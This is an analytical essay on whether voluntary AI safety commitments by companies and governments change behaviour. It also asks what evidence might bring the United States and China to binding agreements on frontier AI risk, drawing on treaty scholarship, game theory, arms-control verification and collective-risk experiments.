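# Do non-binding AI commitments work, and what evidence would bring great powers to binding agreement on frontier risk?

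## AI pledges and what it means for one to work

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems and many governments have made public promises about safety. Companies have promised to let outsiders test new models before release, to protect those models from theft, and to abandon a model if they cannot contain its dangers. Governments have promised to study the dangers together. In 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. None of these promises is legally binding, so breaking one does not lead to a fine or violate a treaty.

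Whether such promises change behavior is partly an empirical question, and there are now three years of pledges to examine. Their record also bears on the harder question of what it would take for rival great powers, above all the United States and China, to accept legally binding obligations on AI.

### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Most of the pledges concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted a similar definition in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm.

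Which models a pledge covers depends on how it defines the frontier, which moves as models improve. Seven American companies gave the first large set of pledges to the White House in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that those promises did not cover. Eight more companies signed two months later, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared new models with the most advanced model of the company making the promise. This change brought in each new best model from a lagging company, but still left out a leading company's cheaper, slightly weaker releases,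 however capable they were.

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from frontier AI models, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. At Bletchley, the governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas that worried them most, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". In a more concrete list for the White House, the companies agreed to give significant attention to whether a model makes it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps people find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems, or can copy itself.

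### Binding and non-binding

A non-binding commitment is a public promise by a company or state that creates no legal duty and carries no set penalty. A binding agreement creates duties under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce them, so a treaty with no inspectors or court is still binding. Either kind can include verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For example, a pledge can require yearly reports and outside audits and still be voluntary.

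A government can also bind the companies under its own jurisdiction through domestic law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI as examples of mandatory rules. Mandatory rules do not always last longer than voluntary commitments. The US government later rescinded the executive order, while nobody formally undid the voluntary commitments.

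The White House presented the 2023 pledges as a stopgap, "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and they set no date. Other promises followed at a rate of two or three a year. The main ones are these:

| Date | Instrument | Who promised | What | Reporting or checking |
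|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies, later sixteen | Inside and outside testing, security, labels for AI-made content | Companies report on major new models; no monitor |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments issued it for companies to adopt | Risk management for advanced AI | Voluntary company reports through the OECD, since 2025 |
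| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Joint study of frontier risk, national policies suited to it | None, beyond further summits |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first | A published safety framework for severe risks | Companies' own public disclosure, with exceptions |
| December 2024 | Chinese industry commitments | Chinese AI companies, through an industry alliance | Safety testing, data security, transparency | Companies' own disclosure |
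| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | Inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy AI | None |
| February 2026 | India summit declaration | Countries at the New Delhi summit | Wider access to AI, trustworthy AI | None |
| May to November 2026 | US-China understandings | The two governments | Talks, an incident channel, humans in major military decisions | Talks; no published means of verification |

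The Seoul row covers firms from several countries, including China's Zhipu, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The US-China row combines three separate announcements, some firmer than others. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the two sides added the incident channel. The Chinese notice, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches the American fact sheet on the channel, except that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence".

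The November promise is less settled. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese report of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one describes a specific promise that either country could break.

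### Compliance, effectiveness and safety gain

People who ask whether a pledge "worked" may mean any of three things. The first is compliance, which means that the signatory did what it promised, for whatever reason. The second is effectiveness, which is the change in behaviour or safety that would not have happened without the pledge. The third is the safety gain, which is how much safer the promised act made people. This needs to be assessed separately because a pledge can change a company's conduct considerably without reducing the danger.

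Suppose a company decides in March to hire outside biologists and security researchers to red-team a model it plans to release in November. They will spend six weeks attacking or misusing the model on purpose to find its weaknesses. In July the company signs a public pledge to give outside experts six weeks with each new model. The experts do their six weeks of testing in the autumn, and the company publishes their report. The company has complied fully, but the pledge's effectiveness is zero because the company had already decided to bring in the experts.

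Something close to this may have happened with the White House pledges in 2023. WilmerHale, a law firm, described red-teaming in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) as a practice many AI companies already engaged in. Slaughter and May, another law firm, observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the signatories would test their models before release anyway, and that the commitment left open what the testing would look like and who would do it. Both remarks concern testing in general, but the pledge was for testing "in part by independent experts", according to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). If some signatories had planned to test only in-house, the use of independent experts could have been new.

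A little notation keeps the ideas apart. Let *P* be the weeks of outside testing a company promises, *Y*₁ the weeks it carries out having signed, and *Y*₀ the weeks it would have carried out had it never signed. Then:

- compliance means *Y*₁ ≥ *P*;
- effectiveness, for this behaviour, is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀;
- depth, or how far the promise would take the company from what it would have done anyway, is *P* − *Y*₀.

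In the example, the company promises six weeks of outside testing, does six, and would have done six anyway, so it complies with a pledge that has no depth and no effect. Suppose a second company would have done no outside testing without a pledge. It promises six weeks and does only three, which breaks the pledge but still adds three weeks of testing. An auditor who scores compliance will rank the first company higher, but the second should matter more to someone who wants to know whether pledges are worth having.

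Compliance is still informative when the promise is deep. If *Y*₁ is at least *P*, then *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ is at least *P* − *Y*₀, so a company that keeps a promise must have changed its behaviour by at least the promise's depth. But depth depends on *Y*₀, and once a company has signed, nobody can observe what it would have done without signing.

Even the company's own plans are an imperfect guide to *Y*₀. Suppose the first company planned in March to do six weeks of outside testing, and made its pledge in July. In September a rival releases a strong model, and managers want to cut the testing to two weeks. They keep to six only because of the pledge. Without it the company would have tested for two weeks, so *Y*₀ is two and the pledge added four weeks. A promise to do what one already intends can therefore have an effect, if one would otherwise have abandoned the plan under pressure.

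A company can keep a pledge to have experts test its model for weeks without making anyone safer. The experts may look for the wrong dangers, or they may find the right ones and the company may release the model anyway. If they find a way to extract instructions for making a pathogen and the company blocks it, the testing has made people safer. But the pledge deserves no credit for that if the company would have commissioned the testing without it.

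A pledge might even reduce safety. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing. If legislators believe the illusion and put off a law, the pledge should be compared with the law they would otherwise have passed. Wang and colleagues also argue that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and can align practice across countries with different legal systems. Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on how likely a law was without the pledge, which is hard to establish afterwards.

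All of this assumes that a pledge is specific enough to be kept or broken, and many are not. The governments that signed the Bletchley text resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and it is difficult to think of conduct that would plainly violate that. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is similarly vague. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Until the two governments settle that, an unused channel could mean that nothing has happened or that one side has chosen not to use it.

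### Which evidence answers which question

Audits measure compliance. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories at an average of 53%. The eight commitments were loosely worded and gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers turned them into thirty yes-or-no indicators. They then scored the companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, but the company may still have acted. For example, a firm might guard its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) very well and prefer not to describe how. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had never promised to publish such evidence.

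We can learn almost nothing about effectiveness from an audit of this kind, because it doesn't estimate *Y*₀. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to clarify whether they changed course because of the commitment. Such a report would help, though companies have an interest in crediting their pledges for what they were already doing.

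To estimate a pledge's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They can compare signatories' conduct before and after signing, but AI companies were changing fast in 2023 for many reasons besides pledges. They can also compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but the selection effect makes signatories look better, because companies already willing to comply are the ones who sign. Comparing earlier and later signers of the White House pledges is also difficult because their businesses differ. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. The first seven included several of the most prominent developers of frontier models, while the second group included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose business is quite different. That difference could easily account for a gap between the groups.

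Laboratory experiments avoid selection bias by randomly assigning people to groups that can make promises and groups that cannot. They can show that a promise changed behaviour, but only among volunteers playing for small sums. Statistical studies of older treaties and industry codes use decades of data on real states and firms, and can correct for some of the differences between those who joined and those who did not. Theory offers reasons why an unenforced promise might matter, which helps researchers decide what to look for, but it cannot show that a given company acted for those reasons.

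Case reports are most useful when keeping a promise meant giving something up. A company that holds back a profitable model has a clear motive to release it, which makes *Y*₀ easier to guess. The same applies to states. If neither Washington nor Beijing ever meant to let an AI system start a major military operation by itself, both can comply indefinitely without changing their plans. Bessent's comment that competition over AI would not affect the agreement is consistent with that, but also with both sides valuing the promise enough to protect it. Only their conduct when they have something to gain by breaking the promise would show which explanation is right.

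Safety gain is the hardest of the three to measure because the harms at issue are rare or have never occurred, so researchers have no series of AI catastrophes to compare before and after 2023. They can measure proxies, such as the number of flaws that testers found and companies fixed, or the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards. But they have to use judgement to estimate how much an improvement in these proxies lowers the chance of a disaster.

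Binding agreement between great powers requires yet another kind of evidence, because no such agreement on frontier AI exists to study. Historical cases show what rivals knew, and when, before they bound themselves over other dangers, but the cases are few and each had several causes. The diplomatic record shows what governments are willing to say in public. An agreement depends on whether they face a shared threat, meaning a danger that each rival believes would harm it and knows the other believes in too. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed a text about potentially catastrophic harm from AI, which the British chair called a "shared consensus" in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). But neither government gave up anything by signing, and a government that privately thought the danger remote could have signed just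 as readily.

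## Why an unenforced pledge might change behaviour

International lawyers have long held that states keep most of their agreements most of the time, even without a world government to enforce them. If that is true of treaties, it might also be true of AI pledges, and the lack of penalties would matter less than it seems to. Political scientists have debated since the early 1990s how strongly this record suggests that penalties are unnecessary.

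### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties and seldom punish one another for breaches. They think this is because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They illustrate the problem with a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras with little time to rehearse choose easier music, such as Haydn rather than Mahler. A high compliance rate can likewise mislead anyone who doesn't know how much the treaties required.

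On this account, promises that require bigger changes in behaviour also need more enforcement. In a worked example, two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff up while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is that the cheated country will raise its tariff again for a while. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% cut. The largest cut that any such threat can protect, even a threat never to cooperate again, is about 37%. The figures depend on the example's assumptions, but in general a promise that is more tempting to break needs a larger penalty behind it.

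"Enforcement" here includes retaliation by the other party, without a court. A non-binding pledge can therefore be enforced if that party notices a breach and can respond.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Many arms agreements were indeed shallow. The 1979 US-Soviet agreement SALT II, for example, allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. But at the end of the Cold War the two powers agreed on much deeper cuts with no provision for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues concede this, but suggest that those cuts may have been shallower than they look because the Soviet system was nearing its end. They may be right, but one could explain away any successful deep agreement this way, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without it. Their argument gives better grounds for caution about compliance scores than for concluding that deep promises fail without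 enforcement. They themselves write that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

### Unclear wording and lack of means

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, take a more hopeful position, which Downs and colleagues call the managerial view. They assume that states generally intend to keep their agreements. They admit that this is an assumption and that nobody could test it by counting cases, since it is unclear how many peaceful years on Iraq's borders with Turkey and Jordan would offset its invasion of Kuwait. But they find it plausible because states help to write the treaties they sign, so the terms already suit them to some degree. Officials also have little time to reconsider every rule, and mostly follow the ones in force. Many also feel obliged to obey the law.

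Most breaches of international commitments may come from unclear wording, a lack of means, or the time that large changes take. The United States and West Germany both agreed not to export sensitive nuclear technology, and presumably meant it, yet Iraq still found suppliers in both countries for its weapons programme. Similarly, a government that promises safe AI is promising how companies will behave, and it may lack the staff or legal powers to make them comply.

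The managerial remedies are clearer rules, technical help and more openness. Perfect compliance is unnecessary. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties with American speed limits, which the authorities seem content to let drivers exceed by about ten miles an hour. They also recognise that a treaty can fail even when its members comply fully. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

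Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged many times the limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner fitted them, although they cost money and took up cargo space. Supporters of the managerial view stress that the new rule made compliance easy to see. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because the two changes came together, it is unclear how much each contributed. They probably depended on each other, since officials can detain a ship only for a violation they can detect.

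The managerial view is weakest at explaining breaches that benefit someone powerful. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the postwar decades, governments repeatedly protected farmers and textile makers in ways that hardly anyone attributed to confusion. In AI, vague wording might explain why two companies do different things under a promise of "independent testing", but not why a company would cut its testing short to launch before a rival.

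### Soft law, reputation and the threat of regulation

Lawyers call an agreement soft law when its terms are vague, when it does not fully bind the parties, or when no outside body has authority to interpret and apply it. Governments often choose soft law deliberately because it is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty, and helps parties with different aims to compromise. It also suits subjects that are not yet well understood, because a loose promise is easier to adapt than a precise one that turns out to be wrong. In 2023, for example, nobody could have listed with much confidence the tests that a frontier model should pass in 2026.

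Soft law can also lead to hard law. Chayes and Chayes argue that states which doubt one another's compliance may settle for a loose agreement and tighten it as they gain experience. In a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, governments promised only general cooperation, but they agreed on limits for sulphur dioxide in 1985 and for nitrogen oxides in 1988. The loose agreement may not have led to the strict ones, because growing alarm about pollution could have produced all three. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that the two kinds of law can also work against each other. For example, a government that disliked a proposed AI treaty could sponsor a weaker declaration on the same subject and treat that as the agreed standard.

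A party that breaks its word also risks its reputation. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have been a military problem, and the Americans would have responded with their own system or another military or political move. If the Soviets had built the same system in breach of the treaty, they argue, relations would have suffered across the board for a long time. The Soviets did commit a lesser breach by building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the reaction was milder. The Americans protested for years and tied the matter to future arms talks, but they stayed in the treaty. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

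Breaking a pledge harms a reputation only if others find out. Dai observes that scholars credit international institutions with supplying the information on compliance that reputation and reciprocity need, but have rarely specified how institutions do this. Most AI pledges rely on companies' own disclosures, so a company that breaks a pledge often controls much of the evidence.

Companies sometimes make voluntary pledges because of a threat that the text does not mention. When American steelmakers were pressing the Nixon administration to restrict imports, Japanese producers agreed to limit their American sales voluntarily. The administration imposed no quota, but the Japanese firms might well have expected one if they had refused. The AI companies that signed pledges at the White House in 2023 faced a milder threat, since the Biden administration called the pledges a first step towards binding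 obligations. A threat of regulation can change what companies do, but the change may last only as long as the threat. Rechtschaffen (2000) concludes that compliance with American environmental law suffers where there are no meaningful sanctions.

### A race between two states

When states compete to build powerful AI, their temptation to break a promise depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is, as a simple game-theoretic model shows.

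Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 10. A state that races alone gains 3 and costs the other 3. If both race, neither gets ahead. If anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each state 10, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 10; B: 10 | A: 7 − 10*p*; B: 13 − 10*p* |
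| **A races** | A: 13 − 10*p*; B: 7 − 10*p* | A: 10 − 10*p*; B: 10 − 10*p* |

If A is sure that B will restrain, it expects 10 from restraining and 13 − 10*p* from racing, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.3. If A is sure that B will race, it expects 7 − 10*p* from restraining and 10 − 10*p* from racing, so racing is better by 3 at any *p*. In that second case, restraint would not make the disaster less likely, and A would fall behind.

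Below *p* = 0.3, racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. Both race, and each ends up with 10 − 10*p* instead of the 10 it would get under mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Above 0.3, it becomes an assurance game, in which each state's best choice is to do what the other does. Both prefer mutual restraint, but each will show restraint only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

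How confident it must be is easy to work out. Let *q* be the probability, in A's view, that B will restrain. Compared with racing, restraint always costs A 3: it gives up a gain of 3 if B restrains, and suffers a loss of 3 if B races. In return A avoids the risk of disaster, which is worth 10*p*, but only if B restrains as well. So A should restrain if

10*pq* ≥ 3, or *q* ≥ 0.3/*p*.

At *p* = 0.5, A should restrain itself only if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is at least 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both choices give A an expected payoff of 6.8. The required probability rises to 0.75 if *p* is 0.4, and it would still be 0.3 even if racing made disaster certain.

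The same calculation shows that a small reputational penalty can change a state's choice when the decision is close. If a state that has pledged restraint loses 1 in reputation by racing, its net loss from restraint falls from 3 to 2. Restraint then becomes the best reply to restraint at *p* = 0.2, and the required confidence at *p* = 0.5 falls to 0.4. At *p* = 0.1, both states still race because the penalty is too small to offset the temptation.

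A pledge with no penalty does less. At *p* = 0.5, a state that races gets 8 if its rival restrains and 5 if its rival races, so even a state that intends to race benefits from persuading its rival to restrain. Honest and dishonest states both have a reason to make the pledge, so A learns little from hearing it. A pledge might still help two states agree on what restraint means if they already partly trust each other. Acts that a state planning to race would be reluctant to take, such as admitting inspectors or halting a large training run, are more convincing.

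The game leaves out a great deal. The states play it once, so neither can retaliate later as in the tariff example. They are equally strong, have only two choices, and lose nothing by restraint except their position in the race. The game treats each state as a single decision-maker, with no companies lobbying it and no third country that might race instead. It also assumes that *p* is the same whether one state races or both do. If a second racer raises the risk enough, restraint can be the better choice even against a rival that is racing. For instance, if the chance of disaster is 0.2 with one racer and 0.6 with two, a state facing a racing rival gets 5 by restraining and only 4 by racing.

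Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, relax some of these assumptions. They model a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. One state can be ahead, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They vary how bad the states think the catastrophe would be. If the states think it bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they think it less bad, the model produces a race that neither can escape or a problem of trust, much as in the small game. The leading state can also pause while the one behind races to overtake it, which counts against the hope that a pause by the leader would set an example. Roussel and colleagues think that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but is growing as concern about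 AI rises. They support this with expert statements and opinion polls, which are only indirect evidence of what governments believe.

States may also overestimate what they would gain by winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive lead, partly because a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. In the small game, if a state racing alone gained only 1.5 at the other's expense, restraint would become the best reply to restraint at *p* = 0.15, half the original threshold.

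### What evidence has to do

Evidence of danger can raise each side's estimate of *p*, but it has to raise both estimates for both sides to hold back. If A puts *p* at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.2, B will race. If A knows this, it will race too, however high its own estimate is.

Evidence also has to show each state what the other believes and does. Suppose both governments privately put *p* at 0.5, but A thinks there is an even chance that B's estimate is below 0.3. A's *q* can then be no higher than 0.5, below the 0.6 it needs, so A races. B may reason the same way about A, so both can end up racing even though they agree about the danger, because neither knows that the other agrees.

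A secret intelligence assessment might therefore change one government's view of the danger without making an agreement more likely. Findings that scientists from both countries reach together, or that each side can reproduce, could raise both *p* and *q*. But a government may believe in the danger and race anyway because it expects its rival to, so each also needs evidence of what the other is doing. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people respond to danger and promises as the game predicts.

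States can negotiate without fully trusting each other. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that agreements between rivals become more likely when domestic upheaval in one state makes the other less sure that the first is hostile. In the game, this would raise *q* from near zero to a middling value. That value is often too low to justify restraint on trust alone, but it can justify restraint under close monitoring.

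### Why rivals resist inspection

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Their rarity is puzzling because arms races are expensive and inspectors could in principle catch cheats. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes it to what inspectors would find besides cheating.

In one model of arms control, an agreement has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must reveal enough that a state would probably be caught in time if it cheated, because otherwise it will cheat. But monitoring must not reveal so much else that the other side would gain more from using what it learned to attack or build more arms than from keeping the agreement. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even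 though both sides would like one. The minimum rises when cheating is quick, decisive or easy to hide. The maximum falls when a state keeps other secrets in the places that inspectors need to see.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him to show that it had given up its banned weapons programmes. That access could have helped the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors even though the programmes had stopped by 1996. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

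Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft. Battleships were huge and took years to build, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Checking would have required inspectors, which Britain refused, partly for fear of revealing how poorly armed it was. Coe and Vaynman find similar worries in the US-Soviet arms talks. Their cases cover nearly 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and the documents show leaders weighing this problem. But the cases come from only three settings, so they don't establish how often it was the deciding obstacle elsewhere.

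Like a battleship, a large data centre is hard to hide, but as with an aircraft, its use is hard to judge from outside. Outside observers cannot tell whether it is training a forbidden model or running an ordinary business service. An inspector with enough access to find out might also learn how to copy the model or where to strike the building. Verifying limits on advanced AI could therefore require a lot of openness when states can safely allow only a little.

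Coe and Vaynman suggest several things that could narrow the gap. Satellites and other remote sensors reduce the need for visits, and open societies are easier to monitor from outside. An independent inspector could report only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted it to keep everything else secret.

An agreement could also build its checks into the AI hardware itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates when such an agreement would hold. On its assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe, a state would have to put its odds of winning by cheating at about three to one before cheating looked rational. Faster detection would make such odds harder to reach, because the other side would have more time to respond.

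## Experiments on cooperation against a shared danger

In the two-state game, each side holds back only if it thinks racing is dangerous enough and trusts the other side to hold back too. Researchers can't test this on governments, but since 2008 they have run similar games with groups of students, who must pay real money to avert a loss that would hit all of them. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind, but the games apply to any danger that people can avoid only by acting together.

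### How likely the loss has to be

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), by Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, introduced the design that later experiments followed. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the group.

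A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group reaches its target. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

The failures at 10% make sense because those groups were better off gambling. The failures at 90% are more worrying because half the groups missed the target, mostly by a little, even though reaching it would have left each player five times better off than if nobody had paid. Paying made sense only if enough others paid, so players who all knew how large the danger was still faced the trust problem of the assurance game.

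### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players, unlike the students in the previous experiment, don't know exactly how much they must pay to be safe. In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

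In one version, the group needed exactly 150 chips, or fifteen each, to escape a loss. Eight of ten groups succeeded. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. In a second version, the group again needed 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups succeeded. In a third, the loss was €15, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel set it after everyone had bought their chips. Nine groups bought too few to have any chance of escaping the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance. When both the loss and the number of chips needed were uncertain, no group had more than a 20% chance.

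The players' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players buy 135 between them. The tenth player can reach the threshold by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 and pay back €0.75. Spending a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15 is worthwhile, and it still is if the loss might be only €10, so uncertainty about the damage changes little.

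If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 1% of €15, or €0.15, to the player who buys it, plus the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone wants the others to buy chips, but nobody gains by buying the expensive ones.

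This reasoning also gives the point at which cooperation should fail. If the range of possible thresholds is *R* chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/*R*. Buying an expensive chip pays if

15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1, or *R* ≤ 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges, each with ten new groups:

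| Chips needed | Average bought by a group | Result | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 were certain to avoid it; the other 6 had a 30 to 80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | No group had any chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | No group had any chance | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 1 of 10 had a 7% chance; the rest had none | 18% |

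Groups did well when the threshold was known to within a range of 10 chips (within about 3% of its middle value) and failed when the range was 20 chips (within about 7%). Behaviour was predicted to change at a range of 15.8 chips, and it did change sharply between 10 and 20.

Those percentages depend on the payoffs. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would double to about 32 chips, and the groups facing a range of 140 to 160 would have had good reason to cooperate. More expensive chips would lower the line. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster mattered little here, but the size itself does matter to cooperation, because rivals who expect a worse disaster can tolerate more doubt about where it begins.

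Real governments would learn about a threshold gradually and could react to one another. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew at first only that the target was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Groups that knew from the start that the target was $120 had an average 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Among the groups that started out uncertain, the chance was 42% with no warning, 38% with a warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156, and 61% with one that narrowed it to $108–$132.

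The narrow warning clearly increased what people paid in the second half, but the rise from 42% to 61% could be chance because there were only ten groups of each kind. Even with the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have removed the risk, although this meant just $22 per player instead of $20.

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does less harm in a repeated game than in a single round. That may be right, but their design could also explain the difference. Their target might have been as low as $0, so every dollar contributed lowered the risk. In the game with a target of 100 to 200 chips, the first 100 chips did not lower it. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which players cooperated more against an uncertain threshold than against harm that grew gradually with no threshold, so a vague red line may still be better than none.

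### What pledges added

Every group in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 and 2014 games could make pledges, so the games can't show whether pledging helped. Players mostly used pledges to tell one another what they would do when the threshold was known, but used them to encourage others to pay when it was very uncertain. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than groups that knew the exact threshold, but paid about half as much.

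Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, compared groups with and without pledges. The 240 students played a game like Milinski's with a known target and a 50% risk, except that the computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. After rounds three and seven, players in some groups could announce what they planned to pay. Five of ten groups succeeded without pledges, and seven of ten succeeded with them. In a second set of groups, the computer took money from only half the players, which left some richer than others. Pledges raised the number of successes in these groups from two of ten to six of ten.

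Overall, pledges raised success from 7 of 20 groups to 13 of 20, a large effect for a promise without penalties. But the samples are small, and even the jump from two to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Players largely kept their word. In the groups with equal money, the second round of pledges averaged €29.60 per group, and players then paid €30. In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players paid more early on.

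Pledges did not reduce production in a game with different incentives. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports on 371 people in Singapore who played in groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce and earned more by producing more, but the group's total production raised everyone's risk of losing that round's income. There was no threshold at which the benefit of restraint jumped. In some groups, players pledged a limit on their own production, voted on the pledges and then chose whether to join the agreement.

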